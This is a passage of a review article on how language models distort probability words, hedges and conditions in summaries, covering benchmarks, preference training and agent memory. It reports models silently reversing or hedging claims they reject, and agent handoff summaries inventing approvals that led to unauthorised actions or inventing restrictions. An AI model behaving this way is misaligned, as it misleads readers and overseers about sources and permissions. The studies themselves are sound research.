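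Professionals also struggle with the distinction. A US National Intelligence University paper from around 2019 reported that confidence levels had confused both analysts and the policymakers who read their work. Agencies disagreed about what the levels measured, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. In the paper's invented example of a sensible pairing, analysts judge that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia and have moderate confidence in that judgement. The paper calls pairing "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical, since weak evidence can't justify near-certainty. The two ratings are therefore separate but related, and a missing confidence level is most likely to matter for forecasts in the middle of the probability scale.

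### What readers take the words to mean

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por asked 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois to read 13 sentences based on an IPCC report and estimate the probability its authors had in mind. One group saw only the probability words, and another could also open a table of the official ranges. Two more groups saw a range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". The next table gives the median estimates.

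| Term | IPCC range | Words, with or without a separate table | Words and numbers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

When the text gave no numbers, readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the official ranges, and the median for "very unlikely" was the same as for "unlikely". A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the ranges in the text reduced the share of estimates outside the official range from 53% to 41%, which is still high. Some sentences were also confusing, such as one that said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Readers who lost track of the double negative would have given a very high figure.

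Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes a much larger study that found the same pattern, with almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the authors intended, and they interpreted them more accurately when the numbers always accompanied the words. The scale itself is part of the problem. When the researchers redrew the ranges to fit how Americans use the words, about 40% of British and Australian estimates fell within them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's own ranges.

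A separate table doesn't help readers who never look at it. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that readers in one of the earlier climate surveys opened the table only one time in eight. The researchers ran a similar test with 924 people, using sentences from US intelligence reports. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant, and the researchers measured how much this range overlapped with the official one. For example, someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%, would score 53%, because the two ranges together cover 19 percentage points and share 10 of them.

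The average overlap was 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets. A link to a table, or a box that appeared when readers pointed at the word, helped much less. Participants in the brackets group could get full marks by copying the range, so the test doesn't show that they learned the official meaning. But readers of a summary don't need to memorise the scale if the summary includes the range.

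### Chatbots and the word "rare"

A language model that turns a probability word into a number has to use either the official or the everyday meaning. *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) tested four chatbots in March 2025 with simulated questions from patients. For four of the ten words tested, the European Commission has guidelines on how often a drug's side effect must occur for the word to apply. The table compares these guidelines with the chatbots' answers and with people's average estimates from *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021), a review of earlier studies.

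| Word | European guidelines | People | Chatbots, average | Lowest and highest chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6%, 6.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5%, 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5%, 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8%, 80.0% |

Under the guidelines, a "rare" side effect should affect at most 1 in 1,000 patients. On average, the chatbots' estimates were equivalent to 42 in 1,000, and people's were equivalent to 100 in 1,000. Schneider and colleagues cite evidence that people also overestimated the risk of side effects from COVID-19 vaccines when they saw only the official words.

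As Jackson and colleagues conclude, the chatbots were closer overall to ordinary readers than to the guidelines, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.5% for "common" was much nearer the European maximum of 10% than the public's 58.7%. The everyday meaning is right when the word comes from a conversation but wrong when it comes from a drug leaflet. The test didn't supply a leaflet, so it can't show whether a chatbot would use the official definition if the leaflet contained it.

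The researchers had instructed the chatbots to give a number. Without that instruction, the chatbots gave no number in 31–94% of answers, depending on the chatbot. They omitted it more often when the question sounded anxious or the condition was serious.

Newer models also interpret probability words differently from people. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions without context. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. In the medical test, chatbots gave "possible" a lower probability than people did, at 30% compared with 43%. Neither models nor people seem to give the word a stable value, much as Kent feared.

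Petridis and colleagues also had each model turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, turn that word back into a number. On average, the final number differed from the original by 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models were off by 26 to 28 points, which is worse than answering "50%" every time. So a strong model uses probability words fairly consistently, but a human reader or a different model may not recover the original number.

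People can also misread a model's hedges about its own answers. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, measured how much uncertainty such words indicate by checking whether the answers were correct. They found that when models use "possible", it often indicates less uncertainty than people take it to mean.

### Choosing words for known numbers

Cerda-Mardini and colleagues tested the opposite translation, from numbers to words, with nine models. They simulated 100 forecasts that varied in their most probable value, from 5% to 95%, and in how tightly the estimates clustered around it. For each forecast, they gave a model 100 estimates, such as "0.08, 0.06, 0.12", and a setting, such as floods, cancer or gambling. The model then chose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven phrases for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

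*Consistency* was how often a model chose the same term when it saw the same forecast again. *Calibration*, in this study, was whether stronger words went with higher numbers. The researchers compared forecasts that had received different words:

calibration = (pairs in the right order + half the ties) / all pairs compared, reduced if the model never used some of the words

A model that called a 25% risk "unlikely" and a 35% risk "very unlikely" put the two risks in the wrong order. The score checks only the order, so a model that called a 30% risk "likely" could still do well if it chose stronger words for higher risks.

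Most models were consistent but poorly calibrated. GPT-5.4, the strongest, always gave the same answer to the same forecast and scored 0.96 out of 1 for likelihood, but only 0.37 for uncertainty. No model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. The models mostly chose "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain", however widely the estimates were spread. Giving them the summary statistics didn't help, which suggests that the difficulty was in choosing the words rather than in the arithmetic.

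The uncertainty result is less damning than it looks. When the researchers scored the same answers against the variance, a standard measure of spread, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57 and three other models passed 0.40. The forecasts were also all fairly precise, with standard deviations (typical distances from the average) of about 0.7 to 7 percentage points by the study's own formulas. A model could reasonably decide that none of them was "completely uncertain", but it would lose marks for never using the phrase. The test does show that models barely distinguished a spread of 1 point from one of 7, but it is weaker evidence of how they would describe a forecast that could be anywhere from 10% to 90%.

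The researchers checked the words' actual values by comparing the models' choices with published ranges for each term. On average, GPT-5.4 was within 8 points of the middle of the range, while weaker models were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine models tended to overstate the likelihood, though GPT-5.4 did so by only about 1 point.

### Which way each translation moves the claim

Reading an official probability word in its everyday sense is the easiest translation to miss, because the word doesn't change. Readers take the IPCC's "very likely" and "very unlikely" to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. They overestimate the risks that drug labels call "rare", "uncommon" and "common", because the official ranges are far below what people expect. A patient who reads "rare" as 10% overestimates the risk at least 100-fold.

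Replacing a probability word with a single figure adds precision that the source didn't have. In an IPCC report, "likely" means at least 66% and "unlikely" means at most 33%. A summary that gives these limits as estimates is usually too low for "likely" and too high for "unlikely". If a model applies a different meaning from the one in the document's scale, the error can go either way, as happened in the two tests of "possible".

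Replacing a number with a word discards differences that may matter. Under ICD 203, forecasts of 56% and 79% both become "likely", a word that people in the health studies took to mean about 72% on average. A reader who interprets it that way will overestimate the first forecast by 16 points and underestimate the second by 7. Smaller models also make forecasts sound more probable by choosing words that are too strong. A more capable model may choose the right official term, but a reader who doesn't know the scale will still give it its everyday meaning.

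## Why models change claims, and what repeated summarising adds

The measurements so far show that models change claims, but not why. Researchers have proposed four main causes: the need to shorten the text, style learned from news and other writing, training that rewards decisive answers, and the model's own assessment of whether a claim is true. Each has some experimental support, but none explains all the changes, and much of the evidence on training comes from question answering rather than summarising.

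### Pressure to shorten

A model with a tight word limit can save space by cutting qualifiers such as "may", "in mice" and "if emissions stay high". The clearest evidence comes from tests that change only the limit. In the KEEP-Bench tests, models kept more of the conditions and facts when the limit was doubled.

Belem and colleagues looked for the same effect in certainty. Shorter rewrites of scientific findings were more likely to overstate the source's certainty, even after the researchers adjusted for the model and for how closely the meaning matched. But rewriting a finding as news added more certainty than the change in length could explain, so shortening is one of several causes.

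### Habits of style

In Belem and colleagues' tests, all five models changed the certainty of more sentences when asked to write news than when asked to paraphrase. The difference was 5 to 27 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the largest difference, often adopted the phrasing of science news. GPT-5.4 nano, with a difference of only 7 points, mostly kept the researchers' own "We find".

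So the requested genre matters, but the experiment doesn't show where the habit comes from. Belem and colleagues suggest that models learn it from the science journalism in their training data. This is still a conjecture, because nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without news text and compared their summaries.

Models also add their own style to other people's writing. Abdulhai and colleagues had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021. On a numerical map of meaning, the students' own revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and all moved the essays in much the same direction.

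One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku was asked to correct only the grammar, but it reversed the comparison to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also deleted the hedge "perhaps" and added a condition, that America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". The new sentence no longer makes sense as an argument.

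The prompts also included an expert's feedback on each essay. Some of that feedback was about the argument, which may have encouraged larger changes. The map reflects style as well as content, so it can't show how many essays ended up with a different conclusion.

In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and about half could use GPT-4o mini. In relative terms, essays by people who relied heavily on the model were neutral 68.9% more often than essays by people without access to it. The heavy users chose to rely on the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

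### Training on people's preferences

Developers often finish a chatbot's training by asking people to pick the better answer from each of many pairs. They train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict those choices, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If people tend to reject hedged answers, the chatbot will learn to leave hedges out.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined each link in this process:

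- *The chatbots.* In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the versions from before this training expressed uncertainty more often than certainty. The version from after it did the reverse.
- *The reward model.* One widely available reward model scored openings to an answer about a capital city. Plain statements ("It's...") averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty ("I'm certain it's...") 0.82, and expressions of uncertainty −1.86.
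- *The people.* In the data used to train that reward model, 5.02% of rejected texts expressed uncertainty, compared with 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%.

People seemed to favour plain statements over hedges and assurances. When a summariser deletes "may", it leaves a plain statement, which readers treat as confident. In a trivia game, 25 players relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers with "I'm certain".

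The differences in people's choices were small, and the chatbots date from 2023 or earlier. A later test suggests that the bias has persisted in reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge.

Preference training can also add hedges. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images. The researchers used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO) to train it on pairs of answers rated by another language model. Afterwards, it used "appears to" about twice as often and "seems to" about four times as often. The training probably passes on the raters' tastes, and human raters have tended to dislike hedges.

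### Claims the model treats as false

A model might also strengthen claims it agrees with and weaken those it rejects. Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's view of a scientific finding and how the model changed the finding's stated certainty. But *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found a large effect for claims that models firmly reject.

They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, most of them presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair differed only in the claim, which either agreed or conflicted with what models treat as true. The main measure was a gap:

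gap = faithful summaries of agreeing claims (%) − faithful summaries of conflicting claims (%)

Every model summarised agreeing documents faithfully more often than conflicting ones, with gaps of 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, faithfully summarising about 99% of the agreeing documents and 66.7% of the conflicting ones. Larger models often had larger gaps. Llama 3.1's gap rose from 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters to 26.1 with 70 billion.

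Some unfaithful summaries made the claim less certain, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "claims". Others called it "debunked", or replaced it with its negation without saying so. Refusals, which a user can at least see, also counted as unfaithful and made up most of Claude's failures on misinformation and social bias. On the same topics, the DPO-trained version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed the claim in 46.9% of cases.

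Softening was more common with real text. Seven models summarised 328 social media posts containing health misinformation, and 37–46% of their summaries were unfaithful when the prompt asked only for a summary. Most of the unfaithful summaries added hedges. Across this prompt and a second one, only 2 of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim. The test included no comparable posts making true claims, so it can't show how many of the changes occurred because the claims were false.

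#### How training affects the gap

Tulu 3's developers released versions from different stages of training. On misinformation and social bias, the 70B model summarised 90.9% of conflicting documents faithfully before direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 36.3% afterwards. Hedging rose only from 2.3% to 4.9%, while silent reversals rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Zahraei and colleagues then rebuilt the DPO data so that the faithful summary of a conflicting source was the preferred answer, and reran only the DPO stage. The gap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. This is the most direct evidence that preference training changes how models summarise, though it concerns claims that models reject, not ordinary hedges. Safety training explains only part of the effect. In a separate run, removing safety data reduced the overall gap from 21.8 to 20.2 points, although it helped more on sensitive topics.

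These results can fit with those of Belem and colleagues, because models may have no firm view on most specialised scientific findings. The gap was close to zero when Zahraei and colleagues used political, historical or unsettled scientific claims, on which they expected models to have no confident view.

#### Whether a summary should correct its source

A summary that softens a study's false claim may leave readers closer to the truth, but it misleads them about the study. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish a request to summarise a document's claims from a question such as "should I drink bleach?", where a model should intervene. A health official who tracks rumours needs to know how forcefully a post makes its claim. A doctor needs to know which symptoms a patient reported, even if they sound implausible.

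Silent correction also works only if the model is right. When Claude Sonnet had to reason step by step before summarising, it faithfully reported only 42.4% of the documents whose claims agreed with accepted knowledge. It often treated these documents as parodies or thought experiments, apparently because some correct claims sounded surprising. A summariser that behaves this way could also weaken claims about a real discovery that overturns the accepted view.

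When other evidence contradicts a claim, it is usually better for the summary to give the claim at full strength and add a separate note about the contradiction. Zahraei and colleagues count such summaries as faithful, but a prompt that demands faithfulness can accidentally prevent them. When one prompt forbade any added knowledge, opinion or judgement, Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points, because the model had often relied on these notes.

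### The arithmetic of a chain

A summary often becomes the source for another one, as when a chatbot condenses a news story that was based on a press release. If a qualifier survives each step with probability *r*, the chance that it survives *n* steps is:

P(survives *n* steps) = rⁿ

| Chance of surviving one step | After 3 steps | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
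| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

A claim with several qualifiers is more likely to lose at least one. If it has three, and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving a round of summarising, the chance that all three survive five rounds is 0.9¹⁵, or 21%.

The formula assumes that every remaining qualifier has the same chance of surviving the next step. Suppose instead that half of a document's qualifiers always survive, and the other half survive each step 80% of the time. The average survival rate for the first step is 90%, which the formula would extend to 35% after ten steps. But 55% would remain, because the qualifiers that are easily lost mostly disappear in the early steps, leaving those that always survive.

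The X-ray paraphrases in Belem and colleagues' study show a similar slowdown. Claude Haiku's first round made a fifth of the sentences more certain, and after five rounds the share was 40%. It would have been 67% if every round had made a fifth of the remaining sentences more certain. Many of the sentences expressed little or no uncertainty to begin with.

If one summary changes "could be" to "may be", a summary of that summary may be more likely to use "is". But if a summariser checks the original document at each step, it can restore a qualifier that an earlier summary dropped, so the loss need not accumulate.

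### Experiments with long chains

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had small models translate English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times. One news story reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off the lorry and wrote off a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion. The figure 50,000 appears in every version shown, but it changes from the value of a car to a fine and then to a compensation payment.

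Chains through French did much less damage than chains through Thai. To measure the damage, the researchers split each text into small factual claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. In chains that used two or four other languages and at least two models, only 5–8% of the claims were still supported after ten rounds, and about 4% after 100. A constant survival rate that left 6% after ten rounds would leave practically nothing after 100, so the simple formula fails here too. The last few per cent may be durable facts or errors in Claude's checking.

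The researchers also asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving the full meaning. Facts disappeared more steadily in this test, and the loss had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. In the translation chains, a more restrictive prompt and a lower temperature reduced the damage. At a temperature near zero, accuracy through French fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, perhaps because the model had reached wording it could reproduce. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0 worsened the distortion of certainty in single rewrites.

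#### Where chains settle

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied whether chains drift towards a particular kind of text. Six models rephrased, continued or took inspiration from 20 starting texts over 50 steps. The researchers measured each text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length, and fitted a line relating its final value to its starting value:

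final value = I + s × starting value

If *s* is between −1 and 1, repeating the process pulls texts towards a fixed point, called an *attractor*, at *I* / (1 − *s*). For example, if reading difficulty is measured in years of schooling, *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2, the attractor is 10. A text that starts at 15 ends at 11, and one that starts at 5 ends at 9.

Rephrasing affected the texts less strongly than the more open-ended tasks did. Even so, the result of a single step often didn't predict the result of a long chain. When models wrote new texts inspired by old ones, Mistral 7B's first outputs were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic.

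Perez and colleagues didn't measure certainty or conditions. If certainty also has an attractor, a chain of summaries could shift cautious and bold claims until they sounded equally certain. Nobody seems to have tested this over long chains. Both studies also used models that are now old and mostly small.

### Agents that rely on their own notes

AI agents can create chains without anyone asking for a second summary. An agent on a long task may save notes from earlier conversations and later act on them without rereading the originals. If a note leaves out a condition, the agent may have no way to recover it.

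*MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested four memory systems for agents. One set of questions used rules such as "Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation". The system stored a short essay containing the rule, and a model then had to say whether Sylas would draw a map after meditating. If the stored note contains only the claim that Sylas draws elaborate maps, the model is likely to answer yes. The easy version of the test put the whole rule in one sentence, while the hard version spread it over three.

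An overall score could hide the lost conditions. The correct answer was yes for 32 of the 100 easy questions and 49 of the 100 hard ones, so a system that always dropped the condition and answered yes would score higher on the hard set. Garg and colleagues therefore had a model inspect the stored notes and classify each error. They found that longer notes helped on tasks where summarising was the weak point. A stronger language model or more retrieved notes improved results little across the benchmark and sometimes made them worse.

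#### Permissions in handoff notes

An agent can also run out of room for its history. It then writes a handoff summary, and a fresh copy of the model continues from it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether these summaries contain rules that the record doesn't support. Two small open models worked on invented office and coding tasks. Each task had a definitive list of permitted actions, but the copy that took over saw only general instructions and the summary.

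| Unsupported statement | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| An action is forbidden or needs approval | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| An action has approval or needs none | 0.1% | 1.3% |

These shares of all readable summaries come from a set of new tasks. They are probably too low, because two AI readers checked only the summaries that a simpler program had flagged. In a sample from another set, Chu also confirmed 12 items that the AI readers had not.

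In one task, a manager approved a rename and then withdrew the approval. In the summary, this became approval on one condition. The next copy went ahead with the rename in two of four runs, but in none when Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler. Across two sets of such false approvals, this replacement reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs. Chu decided to pool the two sets only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs.

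Invented restrictions had a less certain effect. In the test Chu planned in advance, removing the restriction from the summary cut the number of runs in which the next copy sought confirmation from 126 to 119, out of 148, a difference that chance could easily explain.

The wording of the general instructions was one cause of the invented restrictions. The original instructions said, "Some actions need approval." Replacing this with a sentence about where approval requirements come from cut the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. The agents still asked for the approvals they needed about as often as before.

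Even a low error rate can matter when an agent hands off work many times. If each handoff independently had a 1.3% chance of introducing a false approval, the chance of at least one in 50 handoffs would be 1 − 0.987⁵⁰, or about 48%. The true figure could be quite different, because Chu's tasks deliberately included a tempting forbidden action and the study measured errors at a single handoff.

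## What faithfulness benchmarks catch and miss

Researchers who test summarisers can't read every output, so they use programs to check whether a source supports its summary. These programs catch some kinds of proposition drift but can miss others because of how they compare texts. Even a program that makes no mistakes will pass a relative risk given without its baseline, because the source supports the figure.

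### How programs score a summary

Most methods are based on *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "the town flooded twice in May" entails "the town flooded in May", but not the other way round. Kaliutau's test checks for entailment by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out.

An *entailment model* learns from pairs of texts that people have labelled. Given a source and a summary, it estimates how likely the source is to entail the summary, contradict it or do neither. Long documents are hard for such models, so a common method compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and keeps the best match:

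score = average, over the summary's sentences, of the highest entailment probability from any source sentence

Scoring a summary against individual source sentences can hide a lost condition. Suppose a source says, "The town has a 70% chance of flooding by 2050. This assumes that emissions stay high." A summary that repeats only the first sentence gets the top score because it matches that sentence exactly.

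*Claim splitting* uses a language model to break the summary into small claims, then checks each one against the source:

score = supported claims / all claims

A summary with nine supported claims out of ten scores 90%, whether the tenth gets a minor date wrong or removes the condition from the main forecast. Splitting a summary into claims can also separate a forecast from its condition. For example, a source may give a 70% chance of a flood if emissions stay high and 20% if they fall, while the summary reads, "If emissions fall, there is a 70% chance of a flood." A careless split produces two claims, "emissions may fall" and "there is a 70% chance of a flood". A checker can find both in the source and miss the error.

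In *question answering*, a program also works from the summary, writing questions about it, answering them from each text and counting how often the answers match. "What is the chance of a flood?" gets "70%" from both the source and a summary that dropped the condition. "What is the chance if emissions fall?" would expose the problem, but the program is unlikely to generate that question if the summary never mentions emissions.

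An LLM judge reads the source and the summary and gives a verdict, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. Many rubrics are lists of yes/no checks, all of which a summary must pass. A judge can connect a forecast to a condition three paragraphs later, but its verdict depends heavily on the rubric.

### Five drifted summaries

The table shows the strict-entailment verdict for an invented example of each main kind of drift. The verdicts follow from the definition of entailment, not from running a program.

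| Source | Summary | Does the source entail it? | How it could pass a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a 14% chance that officials will confirm alien life this year. | There is a 14% chance that alien life exists. | No | Question answering finds "14%" in both texts |
| If emissions stay high, there is a 70% chance of a flood by 2050. | There is a 70% chance of a flood by 2050. | No | A lenient judge treats the condition as a detail |
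| The drug halved the risk of a stroke, from 2% to 1%. | The drug halved the risk of a stroke. | Yes | It passes a perfect check |
| In this trial, 60% of patients improved. | Patients improve on this drug. | Depends on the reading | A judge takes it to mean that some patients improve |
| The drug may reduce pain. | The drug reduces pain. | No | A rubric allows small changes in certainty |

The shorter sentence about strokes is true whenever the full one is, so the summary is faithful. It can still mislead a reader who guesses the wrong baseline. Faithfulness scores measure only what a summary says, so they miss the omitted baseline. The summary would have failed if it had said that patients on the drug have a 50% risk of a stroke.

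The verdict on "patients improve on this drug" is open because a generic doesn't specify how many patients it covers.

### What the main benchmarks label

Early test sets sorted errors by which part of a sentence was wrong. FRANK (2021) had categories for a wrong verb, a wrong person or thing, and a wrong circumstance such as a time or place. It also covered faulty links between sentences, information from outside the article, and bad grammar. An annotator could file a dropped condition under circumstances, but hedges and scope had no category of their own. SummaC (2022) combined six existing datasets into one test of whether a summary was consistent with its source, and helped popularise the sentence-by-sentence method. AggreFact (2023) combined nine datasets and sorted errors by whether they involved a noun phrase or a verb phrase, and whether they distorted the source or added to it.

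Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, used two parts of AggreFact, in which 10% and 49% of the summaries were unfaithful. A judge that approved everything would be right about 90% of the first part, so researchers usually report *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = (share of faithful summaries passed + share of unfaithful summaries caught) / 2

A model that approved every summary would score 50% on this measure. Llama 3 70B scored 60% and 68% on the two parts when asked simply whether each summary was faithful.

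Three newer benchmarks are widely known, but none of their headline scores separates hedges, conditions or scope from other errors.

*FaithBench* contains ten summaries of each of 75 articles, chosen because automatic detectors often disagreed on them. The best detector tested had a balanced accuracy of only 58%. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) raised this to 84% by showing an LLM judge human-labelled examples. *FaithBench* annotators could mark a passage as "benign" or "questionable" as well as faithful or unfaithful. These labels grade how serious a problem is, so a dropped hedge could receive any of them.

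*FACTS Grounding* tests whether long answers stick to a document. Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark, and a second version with improved judges followed. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models may do better. Each score is a single accuracy rate, so it doesn't distinguish invented facts from dropped conditions.

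The company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain unsupported content, and has moved to a larger and harder set of documents. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) lists rates from May of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Each model again gets a single rate, so it could improve its rank by adding less unsupported content while dropping just as many qualifiers.

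KEEP-Bench, by contrast, scores conditions directly, but it is a test of compression for other models rather than a general faithfulness benchmark.

### A finance test with a category for missing qualifiers

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of ten error types, two of which are kinds of drift. "Omission of qualifiers" means dropping a hedge so that a tentative claim becomes definite, and "over-generalisation" means broadening a narrow claim. The other eight include swapped names, wrong numbers and invented causes.

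The researchers had a model write fictional financial documents of about 500 words, each with traps for one type of error. To test for missing qualifiers, they asked for at least four or five heavily hedged claims where losing the hedge would matter, as when "may acquire" becomes "will acquire". To test for over-generalisation, they required every claim to name a region, period or type of customer. One example was a 12% rise in one quarter in the use of digital advice among Asia-Pacific retail clients, which a summariser might report as a general rise.

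GPT-4.1 then checked each summary twice against its source and a list of key facts. A summary counted as faulty if either check found an error. The main results combine all ten types, so they don't show how often models dropped a qualifier.

The study's real aim was to detect errors without looking at the source. One method samples ten summaries of the same document, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree:

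disagreement = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of summaries in each group. If all ten fall into one group, the disagreement is zero. That happened for 99% of the documents with faulty summaries, and the method did no better than chance at finding them.

One explanation is that models make the same mistake every time, so asking again doesn't help. Another is that the grouping was too coarse. The researchers put two summaries in the same group if their similarity score was at least 0.90, and a summary with "may acquire" could easily score that high against one with "will acquire". With GPT-5.4, a method that used the exact similarity scores instead of groups did much better than chance on these documents, which gives the second explanation some support. But the same method did slightly worse than chance with GPT-4.1 mini.

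### How a stricter rubric fails good summaries

A tester could add checks for hedges and conditions to a rubric to address these gaps. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can have drawbacks. The study used summaries of conversations and meetings from SummEdits, a dataset in which people had labelled each summary consistent or inconsistent. Many of the errors are small edits, such as changing "butter" to "ghee".

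Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a rubric of ten checks, then revised it to 11 after seeing how people had labelled 46 of the summaries. One check in the revised rubric was about certainty, and another was about whether the summary kept conditions and qualifiers, so that no claim was "made unconditional". On a separate set of 100 summaries, a judge using the revised rubric passed 78.4% of the consistent ones.

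The researchers then asked Opus to review its own rubric for gaps. It added three checks:

- whether the summary reports the final version of a plan that changed
- whether it leaves out anything that makes its claims misleading, such as the condition a decision depended on
- whether it treats jokes and hypothetical cases as real

Opus also tightened several existing checks. The judge now passed only 54.9% of the consistent summaries.

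The rubric checked for claims made unconditional both before and after this round, so adding that check can't explain the fall. The overall figures don't show which change contributed most to it. After a second round, the rubric passed ten fewer of the 51 consistent summaries than it had at the start and caught two more of the 49 inconsistent ones.

Part of the cause is that a summary must pass every check, just as a qualifier must survive every step in a chain of summaries. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of good summaries, and their mistakes are independent, only about 60% of good summaries will pass all ten.

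Some of the new failures that lowered the pass rate may not be mistakes, because the human annotators may have accepted summaries that left out an important condition. A tester who cares about conditions might reasonably want a stricter standard than the annotators used, but would need new labels to tell whether a failure reflects that standard or an error.

#### Annotators who accept a firmer hedge

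A second dataset, RAGTruth, suggests that annotators do tolerate some drift in hedging. People checked its news summaries and answers to questions for hallucinations. Opus's first rubric for it included a check against presenting hedged statements as facts. After seeing 48 labelled responses, Opus rewrote the rubric and added an exception: "Moderately strengthening or softening the source's hedging while keeping its direction is acceptable." Its note on the change listed "a hedge made a bit firmer" among the flaws that annotators had let pass.

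This is a model's reading of a small sample, but it points to a problem with using such labels to measure certainty inflation, since a judge that agreed perfectly with these annotators could approve summaries that add certainty. The new rubric matched the labels better. It passed 71.4% of faithful responses in a separate set, up from 42.9%, and caught about as many bad ones as before. When Opus later reviewed this rubric without labels, it restored a check on certainty and tightened others, and the share of faithful responses passed fell to 46.4%.

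The pass rate also depended on how the judge combined the checks. In the full sample, 41% of faithful responses passed the original ten checks when the judge answered each one separately, and 75% passed when the same checks appeared as a paragraph and the judge gave one overall verdict. A judge giving an overall verdict is more lenient about a borderline inference, but could be equally lenient about a missing condition.

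#### Checks for missing information

The instructions for both rubrics said that leaving information out was fine. Under that standard, a relative risk without its baseline should pass.

Asgari and colleagues' third task did require complete answers. An AI agent wrote reports on security weaknesses in invented computer systems, and some of the reports missed a weakness. Without a rubric, Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved every incomplete report because it had not been told to look for omissions. A rubric that Opus had revised using labelled reports included an open question about any other real weakness, and it caught all 12 omissions that the rubric's author had not anticipated. When Opus reviewed the rubric further without labels, it removed most such questions as too vague, and the catch rate fell to 25% in one run and 8% in another.

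To find out which checks are useful, the researchers divided responsibility for each failure equally among the checks that caused it. If three checks fail a report, each gets a third of the credit if the report was flawed, or a third of the blame if it was good. Over all the revisions, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had failed a good report. A tester could use the same method to decide whether a check for conditions is worth keeping.

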